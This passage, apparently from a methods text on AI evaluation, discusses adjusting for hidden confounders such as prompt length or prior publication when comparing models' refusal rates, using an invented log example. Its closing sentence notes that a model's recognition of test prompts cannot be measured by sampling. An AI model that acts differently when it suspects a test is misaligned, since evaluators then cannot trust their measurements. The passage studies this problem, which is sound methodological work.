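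Nobody knows how large such imbalances usually are once an analyst has adjusted for length, format and topic. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that the data contain no evidence about a hidden variable, so researchers have to rely on experts for plausible values. For some features, AI evaluators can instead run an experiment to measure how strongly the feature affects refusals or harmful answers, and sample logged prompts to estimate how common it is for each model. In the invented log, checking whether 200 long prompts from each model were already public would estimate the 40-point imbalance to within about 9 points, and the analyst could then adjust for it. This doesn't work for test recognition, because a sample of prompts doesn't show which ones a model took for a test.
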